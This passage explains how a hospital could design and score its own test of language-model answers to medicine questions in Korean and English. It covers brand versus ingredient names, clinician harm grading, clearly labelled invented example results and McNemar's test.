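A hospital can fill this gap with a fairly small test of its own. It could start with 100 real questions about medicines from its patients and staff, with personal details removed. Pharmacists would write the correct answers from current Korean labels and guidelines. Only about half of the questions should call for a warning, so that a model can't score well by adding one to every answer. Some questions should cover products sold only in Korea, and some should leave out a necessary fact, so that the correct response is a follow-up question.

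Each question needs the three versions suggested earlier: Korean with the brand name, Korean with the ingredient names, and English with the ingredient names. A bilingual clinician should check that the versions match. The hospital then runs all three through the exact system it plans to use, including any document search or drug lookup, and repeats each one to see how much the answers vary by chance.

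Two clinicians who know Korean products separately grade every answer for harm, for example from 0 (none) to 3 (could cause lasting injury or death). They should agree beforehand on how to score a missing warning, because the raters in the Hausa study disagreed mostly about evasive or incomplete answers. They will see which language an answer is in, but they needn't know which model wrote it or whether the model used a lookup.

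The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Version of the question | Seriously harmful answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| English, ingredient names | 3 |
| Korean, ingredient names | 5 |
| Korean, brand names | 14 |
| Korean, brand names, with drug lookup | 6 |

Here, asking in Korean adds two harmful answers and using brand names adds nine. Translating the questions would therefore do little, while the drug lookup removes eight harmful answers. To check whether the effect of the brand names could be due to chance, the hospital compares the answers question by question. Suppose 11 questions had a harmful answer only with the brand name and 2 only with the ingredient names. McNemar's test gives (11 − 2)² / (11 + 2) ≈ 6.2, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If 4 questions had a harmful answer only in Korean and 2 only in English, the test would give (4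 − 2)² / (4 + 2) ≈ 0.7, so the effect of the language could easily be due to chance.

A test of 100 questions can reveal a large problem but can't rule out a rare one. If 3% of a model's answers were harmful, the test would still find none about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 questions. The clinicians should also read every seriously harmful answer individually, since one wrong dose may reveal a fault in the lookup that affects many other drugs.

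If the hospital publishes its results, it can use *TRIPOD-LLM 진술문* (2025), the Korean version of a reporting checklist for studies of language models, whose items include the source, language and country of the data. The hospital should also record the model version and the date of the drug register, and rerun the test when either changes.
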